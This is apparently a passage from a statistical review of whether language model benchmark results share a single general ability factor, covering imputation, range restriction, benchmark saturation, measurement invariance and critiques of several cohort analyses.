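The thirty benchmarks fall into five groups, with an average of six per group. If benchmarks correlate at r = 0.25 and each group score averages m = 6 of them, the group scores would correlate at 0.67, and their first component would explain 73% of the variance. The reported 54.8% lies between this and the 40% expected without averaging. One likely reason is that benchmarks in a group share skills that the other groups do not need, and averaging preserves the effect of those skills too. The groups are also uneven, with nine benchmarks in research and reasoning but only two in function calling.

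The same effect occurs within a benchmark, whose score is an average over tasks. Krsteski and colleagues report that *BenchScope*, a 2026 study, found roughly five times as many dimensions in results on individual tasks as in whole-benchmark scores. Scores on benchmarks with few tasks also contain more random error, which lowers their correlations with other benchmarks. In the Messier corpus, RE-Bench has five tasks, compared with 1,500 in SWE-bench.

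Missing scores probably lower the single-benchmark figure. When a model had no result on a benchmark, Krsteski and colleagues filled the gap with the average standardised rank on that benchmark, a simple form of imputation. A model placed at the average contributes nothing to a correlation. If half the models have a score on each benchmark and the gaps fall independently, a true correlation of 0.8 shrinks to 0.4. With nine benchmarks, that would cut the first component's share from 82% to 47%. The correlation shrinks less when more of the same models have scores on both benchmarks.

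This corpus has large gaps. Ten of the 30 benchmarks have results for only five agents each. At least eight of these ten must be in the largest matrix, which covers 28 benchmarks, and in each of their columns at least 164 of the 169 values are the average, filled in for missing results. The grouped analysis also has gaps, because a model needed results in only two of the five groups to be included.

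The choice of agent adds another distortion. Krsteski and colleagues kept the best-scoring scaffold for each model on each benchmark, and the best of several noisy results is usually inflated by luck. Among five equally good scaffolds, the top score is on average 1.16 standard deviations above their mean. This favors models that many developers have tried, mainly on popular benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which has results for 192 agents. The advantage could raise the correlations among popular benchmarks and lower their correlations with the rest.

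Krsteski and colleagues conclude from the 25.0 to 33.5% that the benchmark rankings do not reduce to one common ordering. They are probably right, but the rankings have more in common than those percentages suggest. When the researchers fitted a single ability per model to the results on individual tasks, the resulting ranking of 74 models correlated at 0.84 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general ranking, which uses a different mix of benchmarks. Such close agreement would be unlikely if the agents' results had little in common. The two analyses also used different models and scoring, so the fall from 54.8% cannot be attributed to any one cause.

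### How retired benchmarks can look like a new dimension

An alternative to filling the gaps is to fit a statistical model only to the scores that exist. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives every language model a single capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = S(α × (C − D)),

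where S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The researchers fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can compare two models that took no benchmark in common, provided that other models link their benchmarks. But it assumes a single dimension, so it cannot measure how dominant that dimension is.

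A 2026 extension of the index has four axes instead of one. Each test-taker has one ability per axis, and each benchmark has a positive loading on all four. The test-takers include nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. Each reasoning setting of a language model counts as a separate test-taker. The score matrix is only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker.

There were too few scores to determine the axes. When the researchers ran the fit repeatedly without further assumptions, the runs settled on two different sets of axes. They then added two priors, which are assumptions that guide a fit where the data don't determine the result. The first required experts to be at least as good as less expert people on every axis, but with this prior alone, the runs still produced different axes. The second favored fits in which each release in a model family was better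 than the one before it. With both priors, all ten runs produced the same four axes, although four of the runs still placed the human groups and 18 older or small models differently on one axis.

The extra axes improved predictions. The researchers estimated how well each version would predict a score left out of the fit by summing the log probabilities it assigned to the true scores. The four-axis version's total was about 1,000 higher than the one-axis version's, with a standard error of 33, and 191 higher than a three-axis version's. Removing both priors lowered the total by only 107, so most of the improvement came from the extra axes.

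When the test-takers include both people and language models, a better fit from using more than one axis is strong evidence that one axis cannot describe them all, but weaker evidence about language models on their own. Average people score 77% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, while highly educated people working outside their field score about 22% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Many language models score higher on GPQA Diamond than on ARC-AGI. A single axis cannot produce both orderings, so part of the improvement in fit comes from separating people from machines.

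The researchers named the axes Fluid Intelligence, Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, Agentic Capabilities, and Legacy QA (question answering). Legacy QA consists mainly of older benchmarks such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ. The eight benchmarks most specific to this axis have no scores from models released after mid-2024, and most of the models tested by then scored around 90%. The priors therefore determine where recent models fall on the axis. The researchers regard the apparent human lead on it as an artifact and left the axis out of their forecasts.

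Benchmark turnover, the replacement of old benchmarks by new ones, can produce such an axis even if there is only one underlying ability. Suppose an older cohort of models is tested on two old benchmarks and an equally large newer cohort on two new ones. Within each cohort, the two benchmarks correlate at 0.90. If all the models were tested on all four benchmarks, every pair would correlate at 0.90 and the first component would account for 92.5% of the total variance.

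But no model has taken both an old and a new benchmark, so the data don't show how the two kinds correlate. If the analyst fills in the missing scores with each benchmark's average, every correlation between an old and a new benchmark becomes zero. The analysis then produces two equally large components, one for each pair of benchmarks, each explaining 47.5% of the variance. An analyst might well conclude that the general factor had split in two.

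The four-axis index does not fill gaps with averages, but it has the same lack of overlap between the models tested on old and new benchmarks. Legacy QA could therefore be a real skill that differs from those in newer benchmarks, or it could be the same general ability measured on earlier models. The index's builders propose running the old benchmarks on current models to supply the overlap, but this might not settle the question if current models all scored near the maximum.

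Calculating each correlation from only the models with scores on both benchmarks avoids false zeros but leaves very small samples. Krakauer accepts correlations based on as few as five models. With five models, a measured correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.99.

### What a comparison between cohorts must hold fixed

It is hard to keep the same battery for long because developers stop reporting old benchmarks, and old models have no scores on new ones. In Krakauer's data, 77% of the models have a score on MMLU, but only 21% have one on SWE-bench Verified, a newer programming benchmark. Choosing a battery therefore also means choosing the models. Only 19 of Krakauer's 39 models have scores on all five of his core benchmarks. Zhu began with 548 model configurations, of which 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Using only models with complete scores avoids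 imputation, but these models may not represent the rest, since testers tend to run expensive benchmarks on prominent models.

The test conditions need to match as well. Krakauer's scores come from developers' technical reports and outside evaluations, which do not share one procedure. Ho and colleagues note that scores from external sources generally come from different scaffolds, even on the same benchmark. Scoring rules matter too. On HarveyAI-Lab, a benchmark of legal work in the Messier corpus, agents succeed in 0.17% of trials if they must pass every check, but average 29% if they receive credit for each check passed. The ranking of the five agents hardly changes (the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.975). A correlation calculated from the scores themselves could change much more, because nearly all the results are close to zero under the strict rule.

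The cohorts also need the same unit of analysis. The four-axis index counts each reasoning setting of a model separately, while Epoch AI publishes one value per model. Merging the settings raises the general factor's share in Zhu's data.

The method used to calculate the first factor's share of variance can matter as much as the data. In Zhu's three-factor analysis, the first factor accounts for 74.5% of the common variance with ordinary correlations and 94.5% with rank correlations. Maimon and colleagues compared their factors with principal components from the same 60 models, and the model rankings on corresponding dimensions correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73.

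Even with all of this fixed, two cohorts are comparable only if the benchmarks measure the same thing in both, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. Federiakin describes how a single question can violate it when two groups of equal ability perform differently on that question. For whole benchmarks, the loadings must be the same in each cohort, so that a given difference in general ability corresponds to the same difference in score. The comparison must use loadings in the original units, because standardised loadings also change when the models in a cohort are closer in ability.

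Suppose that on each of five benchmarks, a model one standard deviation higher in general ability scores 10 points more, and benchmark-specific differences have a standard deviation of 5 points. The general factor then accounts for 100/125, or 80%, of the variance. Now suppose that developers begin training on material that resembles one of the benchmarks, and the same difference in general ability adds only 2 points there. The factor's share falls to 4/29, or 14%, on that benchmark and to 67% on average. The average has dropped by 13 percentage points, even though the other four benchmarks are as closely related as before.

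*Position* (2025), which argues against applying human tests to AI, gives the example of fine-tuning a model, or training it further, on legal questions. This may raise the model's score on a broad test such as MMLU, but the paper says it would be absurd to call the change an increase in general intelligence. It concludes that researchers cannot claim measurement invariance (that a test measures the same thing in every model) across models with different amounts and kinds of fine-tuning.

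This condition is hard to test. The usual method is to match groups on ability and check whether their scores still differ. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that this method fails for benchmarks translated into several languages, because the language itself affects how well models perform. It also found no earlier systematic test of invariance across languages for language model benchmarks. Comparing cohorts raises a similar problem, because newer models are usually more able. A researcher could instead fit one factor model to both cohorts, force the loadings to be equal and check whether the fit becomes much worse. That requires far more language models than the three to eight in each of Krakauer's periods.

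Krakauer offers a rougher check by adding models in order of release and measuring how far the first component's weight vector rotates at each step. With four benchmarks, it never rotated by more than 0.57 degrees. With GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark, adding DeepSeek V3 rotated it by 6.4 degrees. The stability on four benchmarks is weak evidence of invariance, because each step adds only one model to all the earlier ones, and benchmarks that correlate strongly with one another get nearly equal weights anyway.

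Maimon and colleagues compared generations more directly by fitting their factors to 48 earlier models and using them to reconstruct the scores of up to 12 newer ones. The average error was 0.10 for the earlier models and 0.32 to 0.42 for the newer ones. The researchers interpret this as newer models moving within the existing structure, but changed loadings would also produce errors three to four times as large. Fitting the factors to the earlier models gave those models an advantage. This probably does not explain the whole gap, because the error was still only about 0.10 in a separate test that left each of 20 models out of the fit in turn. The largest errors came from models in one family, which suggests a change specific to that family more than one across all the newer models.

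## What happens to the factor when the models compared are closer in ability?

Benchmark scores can correlate less strongly when the models compared are closer in ability, even if the benchmarks and testing conditions are the same. This effect is called range restriction. Height, for example, predicts success at basketball much better among all adults than among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Range restriction could produce a decline in the general factor like the one Krakauer reports between cohorts, even if the relation between ability and scores had not changed.

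### The arithmetic of range restriction

Suppose that general ability supplies 90% of the variance of every benchmark in a battery, and that the other 10% is specific to each benchmark. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.90. In a second group of models, general ability varies less, with a standard deviation that is only a fraction u of the first group's. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the general part shrinks from 0.9 to 0.9u². The specific part stays at 0.1, because the models' particular strengths and weaknesses are as large as before. The correlation is the shared variance divided by the whole variance of a benchmark:

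r = 0.9u² / (0.9u² + 0.1).

With u = 0.55, the general part of the variance is 0.27, and the correlation between benchmarks is 0.27/0.37, or 0.73. For four benchmarks, the first component's share of total variance falls from 92.5% to 80%. But a given difference in general ability still produces the same score difference on each benchmark as before.

| Spread of ability (u) | Correlation | Share with four benchmarks | Spread of scores |
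|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 92.5% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 89% | 82% |
| 0.55 | 0.73 | 80% | 61% |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 45% |

The last column shows the standard deviation of the scores themselves, relative to the first group, which can be used to test the explanation. If range restriction alone lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.73, this standard deviation must also have fallen by about 39%.

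When the models compared span a narrower range of ability, a correlation of r between two benchmarks falls to ru² / (ru² + 1 − r), where u is the standard deviation of ability in the narrower group divided by that in the full group. Weak correlations fall proportionally more than strong ones. If ability is normally distributed, u is 0.60 for the top half of the models, so a correlation of 0.96 would fall to 0.90 and one of 0.50 would fall to 0.27.

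### Full samples and their better halves

*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) compared full samples of models with the top half by mean score. The data came from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, from a twelve-benchmark battery that combines the leaderboard's two versions, and from LiveBench, a suite that includes coding, language and instruction-following tasks. Wang measured effective dimensionality, which is 1 when a single component accounts for all the variance. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets. Its last column roughly estimates the dimensionality that range restriction alone would produce. For this estimate, the full sample's dimensionality is converted into a typical correlation, adjusted using the formula with u = 0.60, and converted back.

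| Sample | Benchmarks | Models, full and top half | Full sample | Top half | Range restriction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 6 | 458 and 229 | 1.88 (1.77–2.02) | 2.86 (2.60–3.11) | 3.2 |
| Combined battery | 12 | 295 and 148 | 2.11 (1.98–2.27) | 4.80 (4.15–5.20) | 4.3 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 37 and 19 | 2.63 (2.08–3.34) | 4.74 | 4.7 |

These increases imply a much smaller general factor. The first component's share of total variance is at most 1/√d, where d is the effective dimensionality, because the square of the first eigenvalue cannot exceed the sum of all the squared eigenvalues. For the twelve-benchmark battery, this upper limit falls from 69% in the full sample to 46% in the top half.

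Range restriction is enough to explain most of this. The calculated values are close to the measured ones for two of the three samples, and for the Open LLM Leaderboard the calculation gives a larger increase than Wang found. It also gives a larger increase than the measured one when all 4,576 models on that leaderboard are included. Their measured effective dimensionality is 1.78, rising to 2.45 in the top half, 3.17 in the top fifth and 3.94 in the top tenth, while the calculation gives 3.0 for the top half and 4.4 for the top tenth. The calculation is crude, since real correlations are uneven and ability may not be normally distributed. But it means these figures can be explained without assuming that abilities are structured differently among strong models.

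Parallel analysis, which keeps only components larger than expected from random data, supported one component in the full twelve-benchmark sample and two in the top half. The second component separates benchmarks that depend on reasoning, such as MATH (competition mathematics) and GSM8K (school mathematics), from knowledge and common-sense benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag. Range restriction probably revealed this contrast rather than created it, because parallel analysis can miss a modest domain factor when the first component is dominant.

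Near-copies of the same model have a smaller influence. When Wang kept only the best model from each of the 96 families in the top half, effective dimensionality fell from 4.80 to 4.33, still about twice the value for the full sample.

### The number of models matters too

The LiveBench result is the least reliable. Wang estimated an effective dimensionality of 4.74, but resampling gave an interval of 3.10 to 4.60, which excludes that estimate. Wang attributes this to small-sample inflation, but a small sample should lower the estimate, because chance correlations make benchmarks look more closely related than they are. Resampling the same 19 models adds more chance correlation, so the interval is probably too low. However, with only 19 models, even seven unrelated benchmarks would have an effective dimensionality of about 5.1, and no component stood out from noise in Wang's parallel analysis,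 so the data are not enough to tell whether these models share a general factor.

The value of 5.1 comes from a formula in *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026), which gives the expected effective dimensionality for T unrelated benchmarks or tasks and N models as roughly TN/(T + N). The formula may also explain the one decrease Wang found. In Epoch AI data covering 31 benchmarks, effective dimensionality was 7.12 for all 49 models and 5.71 for the best 25. But halving the number of models also lowers the value expected from unrelated benchmarks, from 19.0 to 13.8. Effective dimensionality was 41% of the expected value for the best 25 models and 37% for all 49, so the better models' scores were slightly more varied relative to that baseline. Wang also filled many gaps with averages, because complete scores existed for only 32 models on four benchmarks, and calls the result indicative.

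In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of the models' range of ability from that of sample size. Using more than 40 benchmarks with results up to January 2024, they measured how well pairs of benchmarks agreed on the ranking of a small set of models. Some sets were drawn at random, and others contained models adjacent in rank. For sets of the same size, benchmarks agreed less on adjacent models than on random ones, and the difference was largest for the smallest sets. Agreement also fell towards the top of the rankings, and the benchmarks almost never agreed on the best three models.

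These results are old, but the problem persists in Wang's data. In each of 500 trials, Wang randomly divided the twelve benchmarks into two sets of six and ranked the top half of the models on each set. The top-ranked model differed between the two sets in 92% of trials. A general factor that reliably separates weak models from strong ones may therefore not help much in choosing between the best two.

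### When correlations turn negative

Range restriction can bring a positive correlation close to zero but not below it, because the shared variance in the formula is never negative. Sha and Zhao nevertheless found negative correlations in a subset of 188 of the 4,576 models on the second Open LLM Leaderboard. Across all the models, the first component accounts for 75.6% of the total variance, and all fifteen pairs of benchmarks correlate positively. The rank correlation between MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, is about 0.50 across all the models and −0.64 in the subset (95% interval −0.71 to −0.54). Six of the fifteen pairs have clearly negative correlations in the subset.

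The subset contains the models with public scores for every part of each benchmark. Well-known models are over-represented, and at least 161 of the 188 have 14 billion parameters or more. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to this difference in size, but their other results make that hard to accept. Controlling for size lowers the correlation only to 0.32 in the full population and barely changes it in the subset, from −0.64 to −0.63. The correlation was also positive in all seven other groups they checked, which included size bands and the Qwen and Llama model families.

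Another possibility is selection on the scores themselves. If a sample includes only models with high average scores, one with a poor mathematics score can qualify only if its other scores are unusually good. This creates a trade-off between mathematics and other scores within the sample that does not exist in the population.

The effect is easy to calculate for two benchmarks with standardised scores that correlate at 0.50. The sum of the two scores has a variance of 3 and their difference has a variance of 1. The correlation depends only on these two variances:

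r = (variance of sum − variance of difference) / (variance of sum + variance of difference).

Selecting models by their average score reduces the variance of the sum but, if scores are normally distributed, doesn't change the variance of the difference. In the top half of models, the variance of the sum falls to 1.09. In the top tenth it falls to 0.51, which is less than the variance of the difference.

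| Models selected | Correlation if selected on true ability | Correlation if selected on average score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Top tenth | 0.14 | −0.33 |

Using more benchmarks weakens this artefact, because each one has less influence on the average. With six benchmarks that all correlate at 0.50, selecting the top tenth on their average leaves a correlation of 0.03. Wang selected models by mean score, so the calculated values in the earlier table should be 3.5, 4.5 and 5.2 instead of 3.2, 4.3 and 4.7, which doesn't change the conclusion.

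Selection on scores might explain part of the reversal between MATH and MuSR, since a model can become well known by excelling at either. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because even if the subset were the 188 models with the highest average on those two benchmarks, the expected correlation would be about −0.44, compared with the observed −0.64. Sha and Zhao also suggest differences in training style as a cause, and mixing models specialised in mathematics with models trained for other purposes would push the correlation down further. Whatever the cause, a single number is a poor summary of this subset. Sha and Zhao prove that when two benchmarks correlate at −0.64, no average with positive weights can correlate above 0.42 with both.

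The most strongly correlated pairs behave very differently. BBH and MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, have a rank correlation of 0.96 in the full population and between 0.88 and 0.97 in the seven groups. This is roughly what we would expect from range restriction when the full-population correlation is so high.

### Narrow bands of average score

Sha and Zhao also sorted the 4,576 models by average score and calculated effective dimensionality for successive groups of 500. The dimensionality fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They conclude that benchmark scores become more positively correlated as models improve, until different training approaches make the best models more varied.

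The low effective dimensionality in the upper middle, 1.40, could also mean that one trade-off dominates the group, for example between instruction following and mathematics. If all the models in a group had exactly the same average score, any gain on one benchmark would have to come with an equal total loss on the others. Each benchmark's covariances with the other five would then add up to a negative number, so the correlations could not all be positive. Models in groups from the middle of the ranking have nearly equal averages. Because effective dimensionality ignores the signs of correlations, the low value does not establish that the general factor is strong there.

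The rise in effective dimensionality among the strongest models is better supported. In Sha and Zhao's repeated samples of 300 models, it averaged 1.60 in the upper middle and 2.68 at the top. Wang also found a rise, but to a higher value, 3.94 for the top tenth, using nearly the same models. Part of the gap probably comes from scaling, because Wang used correlations, while Sha and Zhao's main analysis centred the scores without standardising them.

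### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark can also stop correlating with others because its scores reach a ceiling. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near the highest level observed and the differences between their scores are too small to distinguish from noise. For each of 60 benchmarks, they divided the gap between the first and fifth best scores by the standard error of that gap, and they classed 29 as saturated.

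That count depends on how they estimated noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as having 100 and its standard error is ten times larger. When they used the real number, the benchmarks ranked similarly (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category out of five. The finding that older benchmarks are more often saturated is probably more reliable than the exact proportion.

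Saturation lowers the correlations between benchmarks because chance accounts for more of the remaining differences in scores. Suppose that two benchmarks have 200 questions each and that models' true scores on them correlate at 0.90. At first, the true scores on each benchmark average 70%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 200 questions, the random error is about 3.2 points, so true differences between models account for 86% of the variance in measured scores, and the measured correlation is 0.77. Later, the true scores average 96%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The random error is now 1.4 points, true differences account for only 34% of the variance, and the measured correlation is 0.31. If only one of the benchmarks were saturated, the correlation would be 0.49.

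A ceiling effect differs from range restriction because models can reach the ceiling of an easy test while differing greatly in ability. A harder test would restore the correlation. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes pairs of models that each answered at least 171 of 180 questions correctly and whose scores differed by one question. That difference is 0.56 percentage points, well below the random error of about 1.6 points in each score, so it gives little information about which model is better.

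Benchmark scores can still share some information about models that are close in ability. *Balance of Benchmarks* examined closely ranked recent models among 57 configurations with results on nine benchmarks. Predictions of which of two models would do better on one benchmark were more accurate when they used the other eight benchmarks instead of four. If the benchmarks had nothing in common within this narrow range, adding more of them should not have helped.

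Very hard benchmarks may also separate models poorly because scores cluster near the floor, even though this leaves plenty of room for improvement, as *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) points out. The correlations between benchmarks in a cohort can therefore fall because the test battery contains old benchmarks that are too easy and new ones that are too hard.

### Dimensions within a single benchmark

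Sha and Zhao also applied effective dimensionality to individual tasks, using tables that record which models passed which tasks. The variety of topics in a benchmark poorly predicted its effective dimensionality. MMLU-Pro covers fourteen subjects, but the models' scores in different subjects correlate at 0.95 on average, and the subjects have an effective dimensionality of only 1.1. BigCodeBench, which contains only practical programming tasks, has an effective dimensionality of 28.9.

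An experiment on BigCodeBench helps to explain this. A hundred tasks that all used the software library pandas gave a value of about 18, almost the same as the 19 from tasks spread over seven libraries. But when the researchers picked the hundred tasks with the most similar patterns of passes and failures, the value fell to about 10. The value depends on whether tasks separate the models in different ways. Measurable features of the tasks, such as subject, library and difficulty, explained only 10.6% of the variation in how strongly the tasks correlated.

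The value of 28.9 is not a count of skills, because only eight components exceeded the level expected from random data, and no more than two recurred reliably when the researchers split the models into halves. The value also depends on the models sampled, falling to 7 when the sample shrinks from 153 models to 10.

The researchers then examined how results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, had changed over time. As the average success rate of the 134 agents tested on it rose from 25% to 66%, effective dimensionality fell by 28%. A simpler comparison of early and late agents gives a fall of 17%. The agents also became more alike, with the average correlation between two agents' results rising from 0.43 to 0.55.

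Here saturation seems to strengthen the leading dimension, whereas it weakens correlations between benchmarks. This is because Sha and Zhao did not standardise the tasks. A task that half the agents solve has a variance of 0.25, but one that 95% solve has a variance of less than 0.05. As tasks become easy, they contribute little to the calculation, and the remaining variance is concentrated in fewer tasks. Standardised benchmarks have equal weight however little their scores vary, so their noise counts in full.

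To remove the ceiling effect, Sha and Zhao repeated the analysis on 70 tasks whose variance had changed by less than 20%, and the downward trend disappeared. They reasonably conclude that the decline was at least partly an artefact, but there may still have been a real change in the other 430 tasks. The 70 tasks are unusual because most tasks became much easier over the period. The effective dimensionality of the 70 tasks was between 13.6 and 18.2, about twice the 7.9 for the whole benchmark.

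### Correcting for range when cohorts are compared

*Notes on factorial invariance* (Meredith, 1964) offers a way to correct for range restriction. It shows that if a factor model holds in a population, the same unstandardised loadings describe every group selected from it, even though correlations and variance shares differ. This holds only if the selection does not act directly on the test scores and does not remove all the variation in a factor.

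Comparing variances in the original units can show whether a correlation fell only because the range of ability narrowed. Suppose benchmark scores in an early cohort of models have a standard deviation of 10 points and correlate at 0.90. Their variance of 100 divides into 90 for general ability and 10 for benchmark-specific differences. In a later cohort, the correlation is 0.73. If the standard deviation has fallen to 6.1 points, the variance is 37, of which 27 is general and 10 is specific, so only the range of ability has changed. If the standard deviation is still 10 points, the specific variance has risen from 10 to 27, so either the models' abilities are more uneven across benchmarks or the scores contain more error.

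When the ratio u between the two cohorts' spreads of ability is known, inverting the formula gives the correlation that the later cohort would have with the earlier cohort's range:

corrected r = r / (r + u²(1 − r)).

With r = 0.73 and u = 0.55, the correction gives 0.90. But it is hard to estimate u without assuming the answer. If an analyst estimates it from the same scores and assumes that specific variance has not changed, the correction will attribute the whole decline to range restriction. Benchmarks outside the battery could provide an independent estimate.

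Researchers can avoid the formula by picking models from each cohort so that both groups have the same spread of ability, then comparing the groups' correlations. This matching should also use benchmarks outside the battery, because matching on the battery's own average would violate Meredith's condition and could create negative correlations. The joint factor model that can test invariance would also work here if it gave each cohort its own variance in general ability, and it would use all the data.

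All of these methods need more models than most cohorts contain. With eight models, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.95. Correcting both ends with u = 0.55 gives an interval from 0.15 to 0.98, which is compatible with almost any size of general factor. The methods also fail for saturated benchmarks, because extra ability adds fewer points near the ceiling. An analyst would have to replace those benchmarks with harder ones that both cohorts have taken.

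The correction also does not determine which range of ability to use. Psychologists can use a national population as the reference group for test results, but language models have no comparable group. A sample that runs from tiny models to the largest will show a stronger general factor than a sample of leading models, and both results can be correct for the models they describe.

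## Has the factor's share risen or fallen between cohorts of models?

In Krakauer's data, the general factor's share of total variance peaked among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, then fell. But each of his cohorts has only three to eight models with complete scores, and a fall of that size could easily arise by chance. Two larger datasets divided by release date show little change, although neither gives the first component's share for each cohort.

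### Krakauer's four periods

Krakauer's score matrix covers 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, from GPT-2 to Gemini 3 Pro. Eleven come from Anthropic, ten from OpenAI, nine from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, five from Meta, and two each from DeepSeek and Mistral.

The matrix covers 14 benchmarks and has 546 cells. The paper reports that 42% of them are filled, but its count of 246 filled cells is 45%. Only 22 models have scores on all four benchmarks in the main battery: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). Nineteen of these also have a score on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

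Krakauer divided the timeline into four periods by what he saw as the dominant approach to building models, and ran a separate principal component analysis on each.

| Period | Release dates | Dominant approach | Models | Average correlation | First component, share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Feb 2019 to Feb 2023 | Scaling up, early training on human feedback | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
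| II | Mar 2023 to Mar 2024 | Very large dense models | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| III | Apr to Sep 2024 | Competition among laboratories, mixture-of-experts models | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| IV | From Sep 2024 | Long reasoning before answering | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every word it processes, whereas a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them.

With GPQA Diamond added as a fifth benchmark, the factor's share fell from 92% in period II to 77% in period III, with seven models in each period. Effective dimensionality rose from 1.19 to 1.62. Four of the five benchmarks and nearly all the models are the same as in the four-benchmark analysis, so this result does not independently confirm the earlier one.

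Krakauer concludes that the decline between periods II and III is "real architectural divergence". In his account, the laboratories at first all trained ever larger dense models on more data, so every ability rose together. They then began to specialise through mixture-of-experts designs, long reasoning, tool use and extra training on code.

This account only partly fits the timing. Models that reason at length define period IV, so they cannot explain a fall that had already happened in period III. Changes in the loadings are also hard to reconcile with it. HumanEval's loading rose from about 0.5 in period II to 0.54 in period III, which means it became more closely tied to the first component, yet Krakauer interprets the rise as coding beginning to separate from broad knowledge. For period IV, he describes a second component that separates MATH and GPQA from the other benchmarks, but the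 four benchmarks he used for that period do not include GPQA.

### Why the cumulative analysis stays above 90%

Krakauer also added the 22 models one at a time in order of release, recalculating the components at each step. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance never fell below 90%. It peaked at 95.5% when Claude 3 Opus (early 2024) was added and ended at 93.3%. The second component's share grew from 3.1% to 3.9%.

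This does not contradict the period results, because when a sample mixes old and new models, the large differences between generations dominate the correlations and hide what happens within each generation. Suppose two equally large cohorts differ by 30 points in their average score on each of four benchmarks. In the older cohort, scores have a variance of 100 and correlate at 0.90. In the newer one, they have a variance of 30 and correlate at only 0.50. The pooled variance is the average of the two variances plus the square of half the gap (15²), or 290, and the pooled covariance, calculated the same way, is 277.5. Across all the models, the benchmarks therefore correlate at 0.96, and the first component explains 97% of the variance. If the newer cohort's correlation had stayed at 0.90, the share would have been 98%, so the steep decline among new models lowers the pooled share by less than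 two percentage points.

Krakauer's cumulative results for the five-benchmark battery are inconsistent. He reports that effective dimensionality rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models entered, but also that the first component ended with 90% of the variance. A 90% share limits effective dimensionality to 1/0.9², or 1.23, which is the value he gives elsewhere for all 19 models. A value of 1.9 would require a share of 73% or less. The 1.9 may be left over from an earlier, smaller version of the dataset, since he dates the start of this analysis to mid-2024 in one place and to a model from July 2023 in another. The 1.9 should not count as evidence of a new dimension.

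### The change-point test and the rotation

Krakauer applied a cumulative sum test to the series of shares to check whether the factor structure had changed at a particular time. This test adds up the deviations from the series' mean, and a sum far from zero suggests that the mean has shifted. He compared the result with those from 10,000 random reorderings of the series. The sum was furthest from zero in early 2024, with a p-value of 0.004. For the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second, the p-value was below 0.001.

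These p-values are much too small. Each window contains all the models of the previous one plus one more, so neighbouring values are bound to be similar, as Krakauer acknowledges. Random reordering destroys this smoothness, which makes the original series look exceptional. For any series that only rises or only falls, no reordering can produce a larger excursion than the original order, so the test would find a highly significant break even in a steady drift.

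The test also does not isolate a decline, because the largest change in the ratio of the eigenvalues was a rise, from about 12 to about 28, when GPT-4-generation models entered the data. The ratio then fell gradually to 24.

Krakauer gives more weight to the 6.4-degree rotation of the first component when DeepSeek V3 entered the five-benchmark analysis. The component turned one to three degrees at most other steps. He calls the larger turn the "Great Rotation" and links it to models offloading procedural work to tools such as code interpreters.

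A rotation of 6.4 degrees is small. The old and new weights have a cosine similarity of 0.994 (1 means identical direction), so the component ranks models almost the same way before and after. The rotation also depends on one model. When Krakauer left out each of the 19 models in turn, removing DeepSeek V3 turned the component by 5.6 degrees, GPT-4 by 3.4 and DeepSeek R1 by 3.2. One unusual set of scores, or one score from a different test procedure, could turn the component this much.

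These data give little support for the link to tools. As Krakauer points out, the benchmarks were designed for models working without tools. HumanEval's loading is 0.45 in the five-benchmark battery with all 19 models. He notes that it is only 0.20 in a six-benchmark battery that includes the harder MMLU-Pro, but only nine models have complete scores on that battery. The loading fell because he changed the benchmarks and the sample, so the drop is not evidence of a change over time.

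### Removing the trend over time

Newer models tend to be better at everything, which raises the correlations between benchmarks in a sample that spans several years. Krakauer removed this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysing the residuals, which are how far each model scored above or below the line. Release date explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. The fitted lines rose by 9 percentage points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH.

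After this date adjustment, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77% on five benchmarks and from 93% to 81% on four. All the correlations remained positive, and parallel analysis still supported one component. A common upward trend therefore accounts for some of the general factor in this sample, but far from all of it.

Because the date-adjusted share of 77% is also the share in period III, Krakauer concludes that the field as a whole is now at that period's lower level. He argues that models within a period are close enough in date for the trend to be negligible, so the period analyses and the date-adjusted analysis measure the same thing.

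This argument is incomplete because the date-adjusted sample includes the period II models as well as the later ones. If both methods measured the same thing, the adjusted share should reflect a mixture of period II's 92% and the lower shares that followed, instead of matching period III's share alone.

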